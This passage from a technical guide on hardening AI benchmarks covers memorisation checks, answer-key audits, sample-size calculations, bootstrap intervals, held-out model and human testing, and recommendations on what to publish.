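A neutral rewrite does not remove the effect of memorisation. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two would have revealed only 6 of the 25 points. In the invented example, part of the adversary's 86% may come from remembered answers that no longer help once the hardening changes the content of a report. Some of the 12 unexplained points would then reflect the loss of that help. The maker can check this by running the whole procedure on newly written, unpublished items. The new items should be at least as numerous as the items under test, since Opoku and Banahene's banks of 40 and 60 new items left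 margins of error of 5 to 12 points.

### Fresh responses and checked keys

Scoring the hardened items again with fresh responses removes the effect of regression to the mean. The maker should also check that the output limit is high enough for the model to finish its answers, because hardened items often need longer ones. In Opoku and Banahene's first run, Qwen2.5-7B hit the limit on 29.8% of the GSM8K questions and their rewrites, and it scored 71% on the original questions. That score rose to 93% after they raised the limit and let the scoring program accept another answer format.

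Next, people answer all 400 hardened items before they see the keys. Suppose they find 50 with a wrong or ambiguous key. The adversary had matched the key on 5 of these and on 259 of the other 350, so its score on all 400 was 66%. Without the 50 bad items, its score is 74%.

The maker also has to recalculate the neutral score on the same 350 items, since the other 50 might have been unusually easy or hard even before hardening. The score stays at 86% (301 of 350). The adversary therefore matched the key on 43 of the 50 neutral versions, which suggests that most of these keys were right until the hardening changed the item.

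### How many keys to check

Reviewers miss things, so a new group should check a random sample of the 350 items that passed. If they find no errors in n items, the key error rate is below p with 95% confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 5%, n has to be at least 59. Lowering the bound to 2% takes 149 clean items, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The same calculation works for a benchmark too large to review in full.

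Requiring no errors in a sample of 59 items is a demanding standard, because a benchmark with a true error rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time. Allowing one error requires 93 items for the same 5% bound, but the maker has to choose between the two plans before checking any items. If the maker starts with 59 and extends to 93 after finding one error, a benchmark with a 5% error rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

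When reviewers find errors, the estimated error rate is less precise than it looks. Ten errors in 100 items are compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 17%. Reviewers' mistakes add uncertainty. If they catch only 70% of wrong answer keys, finding no errors in 59 items shows only that the rate is below about 7%.

The sample has to be random, because the error rate among items flagged by an audit like Land and Bikel's is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest.

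### Why the order matters

If the maker had removed the bad keys before collecting fresh responses, the split would have been slightly different. Suppose the adversary also matched 5 of the 50 bad keys during selection. That means it got 235 of the other 350 items right, or 67.1%. Removing the bad keys would then account for 7.1 points instead of 8, and fresh responses for 6.9 instead of 6. The adversary was almost always marked wrong on the bad items anyway, so chance selection had little effect on them, and its effect looks larger when they are removed first.

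The 12-point remainder also depends on the order. If the 50 bad keys were introduced into the neutral rewrites, where the score is 86%, before the items became any harder, the adversary would get 301 sound items and 5 bad ones right, or 76.5%. The keys would then account for 9.5 points and the remaining causes for 10.5. A wrong key lowers the score more when the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Either split is valid, but the maker should choose the order before seeing the results, or average over the possible orders.

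ImageNet-V2's makers tried to match ImageNet by choosing photographs that similar shares of annotators had accepted as correctly labelled, yet models scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to chance errors in the measured acceptance rates. Only about ten annotators had rated each photograph, and the new photographs came from a pool of lower average quality, so more of those selected had rates that were too high by chance. When 40 new annotators rated each image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set.

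Adjusting for the new measurements cut the unexplained gap to 5.7 points. Correcting for the remaining noise cut it to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 by another. Engstrom and colleagues give the 3.6 figure an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points, but the choice of method alone changed the estimate by 1 point.

### Putting intervals on the parts

Each original item has a neutral and a hardened version, so the comparison should be made item by item. Let b be the share of items that the adversary gets right before a change and wrong after it, and c the share that go the other way. With one response per version, the standard error of the fall is

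√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the adversary answers 63 of the 350 sound items correctly only in the neutral version and 21 correctly only in the hardened version. Its score then falls by 42 items, or 12 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points. If rewriting the 400 original items turns 28 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, the score falls by 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points.

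To get intervals for all the parts together, the maker can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw 400 items at random with replacement. Keep each item's three versions, all its responses and the reviewers' verdict together.
2. Recalculate the four parts of the fall.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results for each part.

This accounts for chance variation in the items and responses, but not for reviewers' mistakes or the choice of rewriting model. A second team's verdicts and a second set of neutral rewrites would show how much those affect the result.

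The bootstrap is also too optimistic if the maker tried several hardening methods and kept the one that gave the lowest score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the reverse problem, in which a leaderboard puts the luckiest of several good models first. They ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the error in the top model's score averaged 2.38 points, and a correction reduced it to 0.73.

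A benchmark maker can avoid most of this bias by choosing the method on some items and reporting results on others. If there are too few items for one split, the maker can split them repeatedly, using a procedure that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed for choosing prompts in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In each split, one part of the items sets each candidate's weight and the other supplies the scores.

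### Explaining the last 12 points

The remaining fall could reflect harder reasoning, a weakness peculiar to the adversary, a lost shortcut or some unrelated demand. The check starts with held-out models because they are easy to test. If three models from other companies fall by 9, 10 and 11 points between the neutral and hardened versions of the 350 items, most of the difficulty is general. If they fall by only 1 or 2 points, the search mainly found the adversary's own weaknesses. Some of the held-out models should be about as strong as the adversary, since a model that starts at 99% may lose little simply because it is better.

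Competent people should answer the items too, with one group getting the neutral version of an item and another group the hardened version. If they score 94% on the neutral versions and 91% on the hardened ones, the hardened items are solvable and the changes make little difference to people with the target ability. A larger drop could still be acceptable, because harder reasoning is harder for people too, but evaluators would need to read the mistakes to see whether people struggled with the reasoning or with tedious text.

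The last step is to repeat the partial-input test on both versions, with the company report hidden. It should use a strong held-out model, and the forced-placement test can rule out position bias. Suppose this model answers 46% of the neutral items correctly without the report but only 33% of the hardened ones, with chance at 25%. That would mean the hardening has removed much of a shortcut, though not all of it. This 13-point drop can't simply be subtracted from the 12-point fall, because a model that can answer an item without the report may still use the report when it is shown.

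Seeing where the fall occurred is more informative. Suppose that, of the 42 items the adversary lost, 32 were among the 160 that the held-out model could answer without the report, and 10 were among the other 190. Its score would have fallen 20 points on the first group and about 5 on the second. Most of the unexplained fall would probably come from losing the shortcut. The hardened benchmark would be a better test of reading reports, but the maker would have little evidence that it requires harder reasoning.

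### What to do when a check fails

| What the check finds | What to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting causes most of the fall | Abandon the claim of added difficulty, or start again with another rewriting model | Trying models until one gives the desired split |
| Fresh responses remove most of the fall | Drop the selected versions and search again with more responses for each | The new search selects for luck too, and needs its own fresh responses |
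| A key is wrong but the right answer is clear | Repair the key and rescore every model | Repairs suggested by models may favour their answers |
| An item is ambiguous | Repair it with the missing information, or drop it | The repair may make it easy, and dropping may remove a whole topic |
| Only the adversary's score falls | Report the items separately, as a test of that model's weaknesses | Readers may treat the score as a general one |
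| Models can still answer without the report | Repair the options, or report those items separately | The new options may contain a new cue |
| Competent people can't solve many of the items | Get better-qualified people, and abandon the set if they can't either | Dropping the items too early may remove the hardest sound ones |

Dropping items is the most dangerous of these remedies because it is easy and looks like quality control, but doing it after seeing the scores is a new selection. Suppose reviewers look only at the 136 hardened items that the adversary failed on fresh responses. They find 45 of the 50 bad keys, since the adversary's answers matched the other five, and wrongly reject one in ten of the 91 sound items, or about nine. The adversary then scores 76.3% (264 of the remaining 346 items) instead of the 74% it scores on all 350 sound items, so the review has removed more than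 two points of real difficulty. If the reviewers had checked all 400 items with the same error rate, the score would still have averaged 74%, because they would have rejected sound items equally often whether the adversary solved or failed them.

Reviewers should therefore work from written criteria without knowing which items the models failed. If the maker uses scores to choose items for review, reviewers should also check a random sample of the other items in the same way. After any items are dropped, the final score should come from items that weren't used to decide what to drop.

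The maker should also set the conditions for abandoning the benchmark before seeing the results. A maker might decide to give up if the interval for the remaining fall includes zero, or if repairs fail to bring the key error rate below 5%. These limits are judgement calls, but the sample has to be large enough for a good benchmark to pass. Opoku and Banahene's rule for claiming that a model had benefited from exposure to a benchmark detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. For a rough check, Xiao and Cheng multiply the standard error by 2.8 to get the smallest effect that a study would detect 80% of the time. In the invented example this is about 7 points, so the maker would often miss a real remaining fall of 5 points.

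### What to publish

Current guidance covers much of what a report on a hardened benchmark needs, but none of the main documents is specifically about hardening. The closest is a checklist by Bean and colleagues. They ask anyone who adapts an existing benchmark to explain the changes, compare scores on the old and new versions, and say how the changes improve validity. They also ask for separate tests of demands unrelated to the target ability, such as the answer format, and for an analysis of whether models' errors reflect that ability.

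The fullest recent guidance on running the tests is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions. It recommends repeated trials, uncertainty estimates, full logs, version numbers and preregistration (settling the plan before collecting data). It also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The document doesn't cover how to build benchmarks or interpret results, but using separate sets of items also makes sense for hardening.

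NIST, the US standards agency, also covers analysis and reporting in a draft it opened for comment in January 2026, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Applied to a hardened benchmark, this guidance and the checks above suggest publishing:

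- the target ability, the abilities the benchmark leaves out, and the reason for hardening it;
- the exact versions of the adversary, rewriting and checking models, with their prompts and settings;
- the number of versions tried per item, the responses per version, and the rule for choosing among them;
- the number of items kept, repaired and dropped at each stage, with reasons;
- scores on the original, neutral and hardened items, with intervals and the order of the steps;
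- how the maker drew the sample for the key check, who reviewed it, what they could see, and how many errors they found;
- results for held-out models, competent people and partial-input tests, including any that count against the benchmark.

Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs each model's result on every item, not just average scores. With those results, outsiders could recalculate the parts of the fall in scores in a different order or run Land and Bikel's audit as new models appear. They would also need the dropped items to tell whether the maker had good reasons for dropping them.

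Publishing everything would let the items leak into training data, so the maker should keep a random part of the benchmark private and put it through the same checks. The public part also needs a version number that changes with every correction, because a score on 400 items, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, is not comparable with a score on the 350 left after those are removed.
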